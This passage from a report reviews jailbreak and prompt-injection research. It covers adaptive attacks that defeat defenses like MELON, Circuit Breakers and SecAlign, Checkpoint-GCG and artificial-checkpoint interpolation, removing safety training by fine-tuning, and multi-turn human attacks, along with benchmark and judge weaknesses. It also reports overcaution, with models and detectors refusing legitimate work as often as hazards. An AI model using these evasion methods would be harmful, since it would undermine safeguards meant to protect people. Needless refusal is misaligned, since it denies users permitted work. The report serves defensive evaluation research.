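The rarer the pairs, the higher this number. Longer sequences didn't separate attacks from natural text any better, because most long sequences are rare even in a collection of this size. A neural language model could also measure perplexity, but an attacker might fool it, and the results would depend on which model the researcher picked.

An attack complies with the threat model if its perplexity stays below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text meets. The attacker may study the target's weights while preparing, but must then send one message through a normal chat interface, with the provider's safety instructions in place. The first version of the paper also capped the attacker's total computing at 10^19 floating-point operations. A graphics processor that sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second would reach that cap in only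 about nine hours.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on 300 requests from the HarmBench benchmark. The table shows the attack success rates on Llama 2 7B, which has substantial safety training, and Vicuna 13B, which has little. PRS places the request in a fixed template and tries random changes to a suffix. AutoDAN recombines and mutates readable prompts, and BEAST builds a suffix from tokens to which the model assigns high probability.

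| Attack | Llama 2: no limit | Llama 2: limit, attack unchanged | Llama 2: limit, attack adapted | Vicuna: no limit | Vicuna: limit, attack unchanged | Vicuna: limit, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 63% | 0% | 37% | 72% | 0% | 75% |
| GCG | 36% | 0% | 24% | 70% | 0% | 60% |
| AutoDAN | 1% | 1% | 0% | 67% | 42% | 55% |
| BEAST | 3% | 2% | 5% | 32% | 26% | 32% |
| PAIR | 4% | 4% | 2% | 19% | 18% | 17% |

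PRS and GCG both recovered once Boreiko and colleagues restricted them to changes that pass the filter. PRS was again the best attack on both models, ahead of methods designed for fluency from the start. On Llama 3 8B, the adapted version did better than the original, at 56% against 49%. The researchers suspect that safety training had taught that model to treat rare tokens as a warning sign, so avoiding them helped. A researcher who tested only the original attacks against the filter would have wrongly concluded that it defeats PRS and GCG completely, and that AutoDAN is the attack to worry about on Vicuna.

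The limit did make attacks harder. On Llama 2 it cut the success rate of PRS from 63% to 37%, and in one of the paper's examples it raised the computing needed 60-fold, from 10^14 to 6 × 10^15 operations. The same hypothetical processor, though, would still finish in 20 seconds, up from a third of a second. A stricter filter, which rejects 1% of ordinary text, kept the success rate of PRS to about 25% in a smaller test. Few providers would accept rejecting 1% of ordinary messages when the classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues flag 0.05%.

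Attackers have to write natural-looking prompts only if the provider enforces a fluency limit, and a service that accepts code, typing errors, tables and dozens of languages has to tolerate a lot of odd text. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) used random-looking text to get past the biological-misuse classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, two of the best-defended systems, in November 2025. A threat model that required natural-looking prompts would have excluded this attack. A fluency limit makes sense for testing a defense that includes a perplexity filter or for comparing attacks with one another, but not as a general assumption about jailbreakers.

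The ranking of attacks also depends on when it was made. Boreiko and colleagues ran PAIR using Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that was already modest in 2024, to write the prompts. Using a stronger model to write the prompts improves attacks like PAIR but not GCG. A year later, Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to run a search from the same family as PAIR, and it beat most of the defenses they tested it on.

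### Twelve defenses and attackers who had read the papers

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, tested 12 published defenses with attacks chosen to suit each one. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team released its results in October 2025 and presented them at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

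The researchers tested only two of the 12 defenses against jailbreaks, both on HarmBench. RPO adds protective text to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains a model to disrupt its own processing when that processing is leading to harmful output. The researchers' reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers in 100% of cases.

The other ten defenses faced prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that an AI agent reads. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction. Eight of the ten were tested in AgentDojo, a simulated office where the agent handles messages, files and travel bookings. The table covers the seven of these that can work with any model, all tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares AgentDojo's standard attack, which is the same for every defense, with the adaptive search, and gives the share of legitimate tasks that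 the agent still completed.

| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
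| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The eighth, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama that its developers trained to ignore injected instructions. They had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but the search succeeded 96% of the time.

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many legitimate tasks as an undefended one. A tester who also counts false refusals may consider that a worse result than the 94% for PromptGuard, because PromptGuard left the agent almost as useful as before.

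The results for GPT-5 Mini show how little a fixed attack can reveal. The standard AgentDojo attack never succeeded against the model, with or without a defense, so any defense would have looked perfect on that test. The search succeeded in 75% of cases against the undefended model. Some defenses lowered that rate, and Spotlighting reduced it to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget would make up the difference.

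How far these rates apply to a real attacker depends partly on the access the attacks had. The gradient attack on RPO needed the model's weights. The reinforcement-learning attack on Circuit Breakers used the probability the model assigned to a specified harmful text. The searches against detectors received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. A chat user normally gets none of this, so the 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers shows that the weakness exists, but not that a chat user could find it.

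Tests of MELON provide a rare measurement of how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent's task normally, then repeats it with the user's request swapped for a harmless one, such as summarizing the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON raises an alarm, because something in the material must have prompted the action. The defense relies on attackers not knowing about the swapped request. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search given no information about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the normal run. When the researchers gave it the paper and the code, it quickly found a way to make the injection behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

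The attack therefore failed in about one case in four when the attacker didn't know about the defense, and in one in twenty when the attacker did. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defense shouldn't rely on secrecy, and keeping MELON's design secret gave little protection anyway. Changing the wording of the swapped request probably wouldn't restore that protection, since the attacker only needs to know that such a request exists.

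The human competitors broke every challenge. On the 29 combinations of model, defense and task that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded on 69%, while at least one person succeeded on each. This comparison favors the humans because the search ran once per case, while hundreds of people might attempt the same one. If 300 people each independently had a 1% chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would succeed. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A public service also faces many attackers, so the collective figure is the relevant one if a successful attack spreads. If attackers keep their methods to themselves, the individual participants' results are a closer guide to what each attacker can do.

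The competition also recorded how many individual submissions worked, and MELON looks much better by that measure. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. The formula for independent attempts at the start of this reference gives an attacker of average skill about a 90% chance of succeeding within 20 tries without the defense and about 8% with it. With 1,000 tries, the attacker would almost certainly succeed either way. Nasr and colleagues are right that MELON is broken against an attacker with enough attempts, but a provider that can stop users after 20 might still want it.

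These rates are noisy because different people attempted different challenges and many were trying to shorten prompts that already worked. In another scenario, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and 23.8% succeeded when PromptGuard screened the input. A filter is very unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably comes from who took part and what they had already learned.

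Success rates for prompt injection don't translate directly into success rates for jailbreaks. A prompt injection succeeds as soon as the agent carries out the planted instruction, such as sending an email, and a program can check that. A jailbreaker usually wants an answer that is accurate and complete enough to use, which takes more than getting the model to start answering. The detectors in the study were mostly small classifiers that their developers had trained on known attacks, very different from the stacked defenses around the leading commercial models. The study gives good reason to distrust near-zero success rates from fixed attacks, but it tested only two jailbreak defenses, both from 2024.

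### An attacker who holds the training checkpoints

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, gave their attacker something even more unusual, the copies of the model, called checkpoints, that developers typically save while fine-tuning it to resist attacks. Early checkpoints are nearly as vulnerable as the original model, and later ones are progressively harder to attack. The attack, Checkpoint-GCG, finds a suffix that works on an early checkpoint, uses it as the starting point for attacking the next one, and continues until it reaches the finished model.

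Ordinary GCG succeeded in 6% of cases against a version of Llama 3 8B defended with SecAlign, and giving it as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used helped only slightly. Checkpoint-GCG reached up to 96% against SecAlign and up to 100% against StruQ, across three models and 50 cases for each combination. GCG missed the weakness because it started its search in the wrong place. Both attackers had the finished model's weights, so the usual label "white-box" fits both.

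A model's developer is the most obvious holder of its checkpoints, and Yang and colleagues present their method as an audit for developers to run before release. An employee or a thief could also have them, and some open research projects publish theirs. Anyone else could make their own set by applying the public training recipes for StruQ and SecAlign to a similar open model.

An attacker needs checkpoints to find this attack but not to use it. Yang and colleagues searched for a single suffix that would work across many prompts on their own SecAlign model, then tried it unchanged on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a related model that Meta had released. It succeeded in 63.9% of cases, while a suffix from ordinary GCG never did. The transfer depended on the two models being closely related, and suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen models had no effect on Meta's model.

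If the original and defended weights are both public, an attacker can make artificial checkpoints instead of using real ones. For original weights θ₀ and defended weights θ₁, (1 − *a*)θ₀ + *a*θ₁ is an artificial checkpoint for any *a* between 0 and 1. With 51 of these, the attack succeeded in 90% of 20 cases, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be between 70% and 97%.

These results are a good reason to test against attackers with unrealistic access. Nasr and colleagues later broke both StruQ and a successor of SecAlign without using any checkpoints, so the audit had identified defenses that would soon fail even against attackers without that access. Yang and colleagues report that the audit takes about as much computing as a standard evaluation. They tested prompt injection, usually by trying to make the model print a single word, but nothing in the method is specific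 to injection. A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests has the same kind of checkpoints and could audit the model in the same way.

### Fine-tuning and published weights

A jailbreaker who has a model's weights can also retrain it, which may be easier than searching for a suffix. Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals, which adjusts the weights to make refusals more likely. The jailbreaker can reverse this by fine-tuning the model on examples of compliance. The resulting model complies with every later request without a jailbreak.

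Someone who downloads a model also controls everything around it. They can leave out the classifiers, delete the safety instructions and write the opening words of the model's answer. Boreiko and colleagues exclude all of this from their threat model, which is reasonable for a hosted chat service, but anyone can download the models they tested. A 37% success rate against Llama 2 measures how well its refusal training resists clever prompts, and it may be some indication of how well closed models with similar training would resist them. But it is a poor guide to what a determined person could get from Llama 2, because that person could also fine-tune the model, which may well be cheaper than searching for prompts that work.

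Open-weight models also seem to be much easier to jailbreak in general. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies (2025) said they were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Part of this gap probably comes from the lack of outside classifiers, and part from differences in how much effort developers put into safeguards.

A retrained model can also help attackers attack the original. Yang and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which deliberately undoing a chat model's safety training helped to find suffixes that jailbreak the original model. They also warn that a fix for a newly discovered weakness may never reach copies that other people have already modified and deployed.

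The bored teenager from the earlier example couldn't fine-tune a model, which takes some skill, hardware and a set of examples, but could download one that somebody else had already retrained. A test of an open model should therefore include an attacker who fine-tunes it, with a budget measured in training examples and computing instead of queries. If fine-tuning removes the safeguards, the only protection left is that the model may not have learned what an attacker wants from it.

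Prompt-level tests of open models are still useful in some settings. If a company runs an open model for the public on its own servers, users can practice attacks on the downloaded weights but can't change the copy that answers them. The tests are also useful for prompt injection, because the person who runs a defended agent wants the defense to work and has no reason to remove it. A defense like SecAlign can therefore be worthwhile even when everyone has the weights.

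### Defenses that have faced adaptive attackers since

Researchers now often test new defenses against an adaptive attacker, and the older defenses they use for comparison usually fail again. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive jailbreaks on HarmBench defeated Meta's classifier Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor, which looks up relevant safety rules for each request. It attributes this to the attacker learning from every refusal while the defense stays the same. The paper proposes a defense that also learns, so its authors had a reason to want this result, but the result agrees with what Nasr and colleagues found.

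Some new defenses have held up, at least in their designers' own tests. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defense against prompt injection that tries to identify the cause of each action an agent takes. In the paper's adaptive test, attacks succeeded in 6.56% of cases with a Gemini model and 9.84% with a Llama model, while several rival defenses performed much worse than they had against fixed attacks. A larger query budget helped attacks on the rivals but not on AttriGuard. The researchers also checked the record of the attack search to confirm that it was targeting their defense and not just shuffling words.

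AttriGuard's tests were more careful than those in most defense papers, but similar tests have missed weaknesses before. Data Sentinel's designers tested their detector, which hides a secret key in a test prompt, against GCG and some adaptive attacks, and reported that it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues then redirected the model to a task of their choosing with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. Although designers know best where to look for weaknesses in their own defense, they have the least reason to keep looking. AttriGuard's figures would be more convincing if outsiders attacked it for months and got the same result.

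Query budgets also vary widely among tests described as adaptive. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an attacker who knows the defense's rules, but not its weights, up to 10 rounds of queries per case. AttriGuard's test allowed 200 queries, Nasr and colleagues allowed their search 800, and one of the attacks in a November 2026 paper on jailbreak classifiers could use 250,000. Surviving 250,000 queries is a very different result from surviving 10 rounds, even if both papers call the defense robust to adaptive attacks.

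Nasr and colleagues left out defenses such as CaMeL, which have the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material. In most of their scenarios, a planted instruction would therefore fail however well the attacker worded it. This design restricts what the agent can do, but it works without anyone having to recognize an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out how to test CaMeL and similar systems against an attacker who knows the policy and might forge labels about where data came from or talk the user into approving an action. Jailbreak defenses have no real counterpart to this design, because the untrusted text is the user's own request and a model can't plan its answer before reading it.

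Monitoring across requests is more relevant to jailbreaks, because it could detect the long runs of similar queries that an iterative attack sends. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that groups similar queries and judges each group as a whole. The system cut the success rate of one standard attack from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%, but attacks designed to exploit the grouping reached up to 100%. The paper also considers an attacker who gives up on getting answers and tries to make the system block ordinary users so that the provider switches it off, a goal that rarely appears in jailbreak threat models.

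The defender in that experiment knew less than a real provider would. It saw a stream of queries without account data, because the experiment assumed that attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. This is a sensible way to test the grouping method, but it assumes that accounts cost nothing.

For Davies and colleagues, too, computing was only part of the total cost. Their search against Anthropic's classifier took about 660,000 queries and $330, but it followed months of research and ran on accounts that were exempt from bans. If half of those queries had triggered a flag and the provider had closed each account after 100 flags, the search would have used up 3,300 accounts. Buying or faking that many would very likely cost more than $330.

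## What jailbreak benchmarks assume about the attacker

A jailbreak benchmark is a ready-made test with a list of harmful requests, ways to disguise or press them, and a judge to determine which attacks worked. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and companies use them to choose between models. Benchmark designers rarely write out a full threat model, but they imply one when they decide what the simulated attacker wants, which methods to try and when to give up.

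### The standard design

HarmBench, released in 2024, set a pattern that many later tests followed, and several of the laboratory attacks described above used its requests. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report on closed models, reports that HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviors, which its designers tested on 33 models. A behavior might be writing malware or arguing that cigarettes are good for you. An attack method turns each behavior into a prompt, the model answers once, and a classifier built on Llama 2 decides whether the answer displays the behavior.

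Some HarmBench attacks, such as GCG, need the model's weights, while others need only a chat window. In every case the final attack is a single message, so the attacker may spend hours searching for the right words but never replies to what the model wrote.

JailbreakBench, from the same year, is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviors. It adds 100 harmless requests on similar topics, so testers can check whether a defense refuses those too. Researchers also publish the prompts that worked, so others can rerun the same attacks, but a defense's designer can train against them. Hong and colleagues list four attacks and five defenses for JailbreakBench, compared with 18 attacks and one defense for HarmBench.

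The designers of StrongREJECT, also from 2024, were more concerned with the judge. They had noticed that many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced answers nobody could use. Their judge, a language model, gives each answer to a forbidden question the score

(1 − *r*) × (*s* + *c* − 2) / 8,

where *r* is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, and *s* and *c* rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. An answer that cheerfully agrees to help and then rambles gets 1 for both, so it scores zero. A judge that looks only for refusals would count it as a break. The designers also found that jailbreaks which got past a model's refusals tended to make its answers worse.

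### Benchmarks in current use

The testing firm Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index on December 1, 2026, which its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes as a composite of five tests. One adapts a test on threats to national security and public safety from *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025). Another, which the firm wrote, checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

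The firm tries to imagine what a motivated person could do with each model. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, since someone who downloads a model for harmful purposes would be unlikely to install one. The comparison seems fair because the attacker is the same and only the available options differ. However, someone who has downloaded a model could also fine-tune it to remove its refusals.

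The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes refusals easy to grade, but it leaves out attackers whose requests look like a professional's. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* covers such attackers by pairing 61 routine analyses, adapted from published research, with 46 fictional projects that resemble real research but conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as they refused the hidden hazards, so a high refusal rate alone would have been poor evidence of safety.

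Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI models, assumes a more persistent attacker. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 54 models against attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, some in one message and some over several. The company collects attacks through its contests and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Its headline figure is the chance that an attacker breaks the model within one attempt. This was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

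MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, has a draft benchmark that focuses on publicly known attacks. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, started with 1,200 harmful requests, written as if by a naive user or a knowledgeable one, and recorded how often a model answered safely. They then put the same requests into known jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages, one message at a time, and measured again. Across 39 open-weight models, the share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a drop they call the Resilience Gap.

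The MLCommons score weights every attack equally, although two of them lowered safety scores a great deal and one had almost no effect. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker attacks reduce the measured effect. Real attackers would have no reason to keep using a method that doesn't work, and many could learn from a web forum which one does. The score under the most effective attack would be a better guide to the risk they pose than the average.

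### Attackers who keep talking

The case against single-message tests dates to 2024. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues paid experienced red-teamers to attack four defenses through a chat window. They saw text replies but no probabilities, and each had up to 30 minutes per behavior. If one person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted it.

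On 240 HarmBench behaviors, the best of six automated attacks broke the Circuit Breakers defense in 5.4% of cases, and at least one of the six worked in 8.3%. Human attackers succeeded in 51.7%. Against another defense, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its internal activations, the best automated attack succeeded in 5.8% of cases, at least one of the six in 10.0%, and human attackers in 75.4%. The human attackers' successful conversations took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

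These figures don't isolate the effect of extra turns, because the automated attacks ran on default settings and weren't tuned to the defenses. Nasr and colleagues later broke Circuit Breakers every time with a tuned automated attack. Still, the study showed that a person with half an hour and no special access could break defenses that standard tests had suggested were nearly impossible to break.

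Conley and Chang tested the same point on commercial models in May 2026. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and ran longer conversations in which the attacker adapted to the replies. The attackers adopted personas, reworded refused requests, split up tasks or escalated gradually. Single-turn attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9%, and multi-turn rates from 7.9% to 88.3%.

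| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The two tests rank the models differently. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was twelfth of the 15 on single prompts and first in conversations, and the other two Nova models also did much better in conversations. Giving the attacker more turns should not by itself improve any model's result, so something else must have changed between the tests, and the requests are one likely cause. Cisco's staff chose the single prompts partly for their high success rates, and among these the models did worst on hate speech, profanity and specialized advice. The conversations covered categories such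 as murder and bomb threats, with only about five attacks per model in many of them.

The rankings are also less exact than they look. Each model faced roughly 466 multi-turn attacks, so a rate near 11% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The margin is probably wider, since each conversation contained about five attacks, which are unlikely to be independent. Seven of the 15 models scored between 11% and 17%, and the test can't reliably rank most of them. But it can separate that group from Gemini 3 Pro, and sampling error can't explain GPT-5.4's rise from 2.7% to 24.7%.

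In an earlier Cisco test of eight open-weight models, multi-turn attacks also succeeded more often than single prompts, by a factor of two to ten, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). Cisco sells defenses for AI systems, so it benefits from showing that models need them, but Li and colleagues had found the same weakness with different attackers and defenses.

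The table below gives the threat model behind each of these tests.

| Test | Goals | Access | Turns and adaptation | What counts as success | Counts false refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 harmful behaviors | Chat, or full weights for some attacks | One message, often after a long automated search | A classifier finds the behavior in the answer | No |
| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful behaviors | Chat, or full weights for some attacks | One message, often after a long automated search | A language model judges the answer harmful | Yes |
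| StrongREJECT | Forbidden questions | Mostly prompts | One message, mostly from known jailbreaks | A language model scores the answer from 0 to 1 | No |
| Artificial Analysis | Cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse, weapons | Developer's service, or open weights without classifiers | Common adversarial techniques | The model doesn't refuse | Yes |
| Gray Swan | Chemical and biological weapons | Prompts | One or several messages, with contests as a source of attacks | A break within one attempt | Not in these scores |
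| Goel and colleagues | 12 kinds of hazard | Prompts | One message from a fixed set | A language model judges the answer hazardous | No |
| Conley and Chang | A wide mix, from profanity to murder | Prompts | Fixed single prompts, then conversations that adapt | Cisco's labels say the attacker met the goal | No |
| Li and colleagues | 240 HarmBench behaviors | Chat window | Up to three people, 30 minutes each | Human reviewers and GPT-4o agree | No |

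### From one attempt to fifty

A break rate of 1.4% is low for somebody who tries once, but a person who wants help with a chemical weapon will probably try again. With *p* at 1.4%, the earlier formula for *k* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives about a 51% chance of at least one break after 50 attempts and 76% after 100.

By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Neon, at 5.7% per attempt, reaches a 50% chance of a break after 12 attempts, compared with about 50 attempts for Astra. The fourfold difference in score means an attacker needs roughly four times as many attempts. The extra attempts could stop someone who loses interest after an evening, but after 200 attempts the chance of a break would be 94% for Astra and nearly 100% for Neon.

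Goel and colleagues say that their benchmark is not a risk assessment, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Contests with AI agents support this. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou (2025) reported one violation for every 25 chats in Gray Swan's arena, yet participants broke all 50 agents.

However, the formula can be wrong in either direction, because real attempts aren't independent. A benchmark averages over many requests, some much easier to get through than others. Suppose that 1.4% of the requests in a test always break a model and the rest never do. An attacker who would accept any forbidden answer, and tries 50 requests at random, still has about a 51% chance of getting one. But an attacker who needs one particular answer outside that 1.4% will fail no matter how many times they try. Real requests fall between these extremes, so the formula tends to overstate the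 danger from an attacker who has a fixed goal and doesn't learn from earlier attempts.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark of 21 scenarios for AI agents, uses a language model attacker that remembers earlier replies, while the defending model treats every message as new. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 1% of cases on the first turn and in 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would have a 14% chance of at least one success, so the attacker seems to have learned from its failures, at least where the success rate was higher than that. Three different attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone.

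Attackers also vary widely in how often they succeed. In one set of Gray Swan's contest totals, 4,508 red-teamers sent 5.7 million messages and got 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever got a break, and they averaged 133 each. If every message had the same independent chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. Many of those who got none may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill and the reuse of successful tricks must explain much of the gap. The average success rate is therefore far too high for a typical participant and far too low for someone who already has a prompt that works.

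None of these scores reflects account bans, which lower an attacker's chances, or the reuse of a prompt that has already worked, which raises them.

An "attempt" also means different things in different tests. In Gray Swan's contest totals it is a user message, in the MLCommons benchmark it is a prepared prompt, and in the study by Li and colleagues it could be an hour and a half of work by three people. A HarmBench score for GCG counts each behavior once, although the attack may have used 256,000 queries to produce the prompt. Comparing a 1.4% rate from one test with a 51.7% rate from another is therefore almost meaningless. FAR.AI's leaderboard, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), partly avoids the problem by estimating the dollar cost of a reliable jailbreak.

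A better report would plot the share of goals an attacker has reached after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts per goal, instead of giving a single number. Testers would have to measure the curve directly, since they can't calculate it from the one-attempt score.

### When the judge is wrong

Most benchmarks use a language model to judge which answers are harmful, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. MLCommons is more open than most about how often its judge errs. Goel and colleagues tested five candidate judges against known correct labels for 921 items, which they had run through all the attacks. The judge they chose missed 17.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones.

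Errors of this size can swamp the result. If the true share of harmful answers is *v*, the judge will report

*m* = 0.829*v* + 0.297(1 − *v*).

The judge labeled 39.9% of answers under attack as harmful. Solving for *v* gives a true share of about 19%, though this correction is rough because error rates differ from model to model. Another of the five candidate judges missed 84.8% of harmful answers but wrongly flagged only 1.3% of safe ones. If the true share was 19%, that judge would have labeled about 4% of the same answers as harmful.

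Without attacks, the judge flagged 20.1% of answers as harmful. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of safe answers should flag at least 29.7% even when every answer is safe, so this judge must wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary answers than of answers to attack prompts. Part of the 20-point Resilience Gap may therefore come from the judge and not from the models. MLCommons grades each model relative to a reference model with the same judge, which cancels some of the error in comparisons between models but doesn't recover the true rates. Goel and colleagues say the judge's accuracy would not be acceptable for a finished benchmark.

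Judge errors matter most for the best-defended models. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers and a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, more than half of the reported breaks could be false alarms. Repeated attempts make the problem worse, because after 100 harmless answers there is a 63% chance that the judge has flagged at least one. A tester who applies the repeated-attempts formula to an automatic judge's scores could therefore wrongly conclude that a perfectly robust model is almost certain to fail. Human reviewers, like those in the study by Li and colleagues, can prevent this if they check every reported break, but that won't reveal the harmful answers that the judge missed.

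### Answers that help nobody

Even a correctly labeled answer may do no harm. One HarmBench behavior is a cheerful defense of cigarettes, which a person could write unaided in five minutes. Conley and Chang count profanity as a category of attack success, alongside murder and bomb threats. These answers break the developer's rules, and a company that runs a customer service bot has good reason to care about them. But they provide close to zero uplift, so an average that mixes them with answers to weapons requests can rise or fall without any change in how much the model would help a dangerous person.

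StrongREJECT's scale catches empty answers, but it rates how convincing an answer is, and a confidently wrong recipe can convince a judge who isn't a chemist. To find out whether an answer would work, a tester needs expert graders or a question with a known correct answer.

Li and colleagues tried the second approach with 43 biology questions on a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. Their red-teamers, who were skilled at jailbreaking but had no technical background in biosecurity, struggled to finish within 30 minutes, so the researchers dropped the time limit and gave the group 240 hours in total. The red-teamers recovered answers to 51.2% of the questions, compared with 25.6% for all six automated attacks combined, but did worse than they had on any of the four HarmBench defenses. The researchers suspect that extracting very technical knowledge takes expertise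 in the field, which attackers in hardly any benchmark have.

Low success rates can mislead too. Hong and colleagues ran 20 attacks on 11 models and found that some attacks failed because the model couldn't carry out the disguised task. For instance, a weak model that receives a request in cipher may reply with nonsense, which a judge will correctly label harmless. The next version of the model might read the cipher and comply. The attack's success rate would then rise even though the developer hadn't weakened the model's safety training. Hong and colleagues also saw defenses turn safe answers into harmful ones.

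### What fixed tests are good for

A reasonable argument for fixed benchmarks is that the alternative has often been no comparable evidence. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate the leading models as of March 2024. Each developer chose which benchmarks to use. When outside experts tested models before release, the public often couldn't check the results, and in one case the UK's AI safety institute didn't name the five models it tested. In response, *HELM Safety* ran the same five tests, including HarmBench, on 24 models.

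A fixed test is also the best way to measure the effect of a change. Conley and Chang sent the same 2,006 prompts to Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode on and off, and the attack success rate was ten percentage points lower with reasoning on. With that many prompts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A contest would have trouble detecting it because participants would have tried different attacks. Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if the success rate of the most effective kinds of attack rises by more than three percentage points, a rule that is practical only with a cheap, repeatable test.

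But fixed tests can stop separating good models from better ones. Stanford AIMS, a project that catalogs AI tests, marks two of the five tests in HELM Safety as saturated in this way. One of them, described in Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, replays prompts from old conversations in which people attacked earlier models. Those people adapted their prompts to the replies they got, but the replayed prompts stay the same however the new model replies. Zou reports that attacks found on one model work on another 15% to 50% of the time, so replaying them will miss many attacks that a person could have adjusted to work. The other saturated test, described in Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*, measures false refusals, so the problem affects both sides of the trade-off.

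Repeating a test on a deployed system may not give the same result. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores on its biology test change from one day to the next, which it attributes to developers adjusting their safeguards. Old scores are therefore unreliable. The changes are also a good reason to use cheap tests, because convening expert red-teamers every day would be impractical.

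Conley and Chang also cite a 2024 meta-analysis in which scores on fixed attack sets closely tracked general capability, while robustness to adaptive attacks tracked it much less closely. A rising score on a fixed set may therefore reflect only a more capable model.

Developers should keep running fixed tests after every change to a model or classifier. A bad result is reason enough to delay a release, but passing shows only that the system stops known attacks.

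### The attackers that benchmarks leave out

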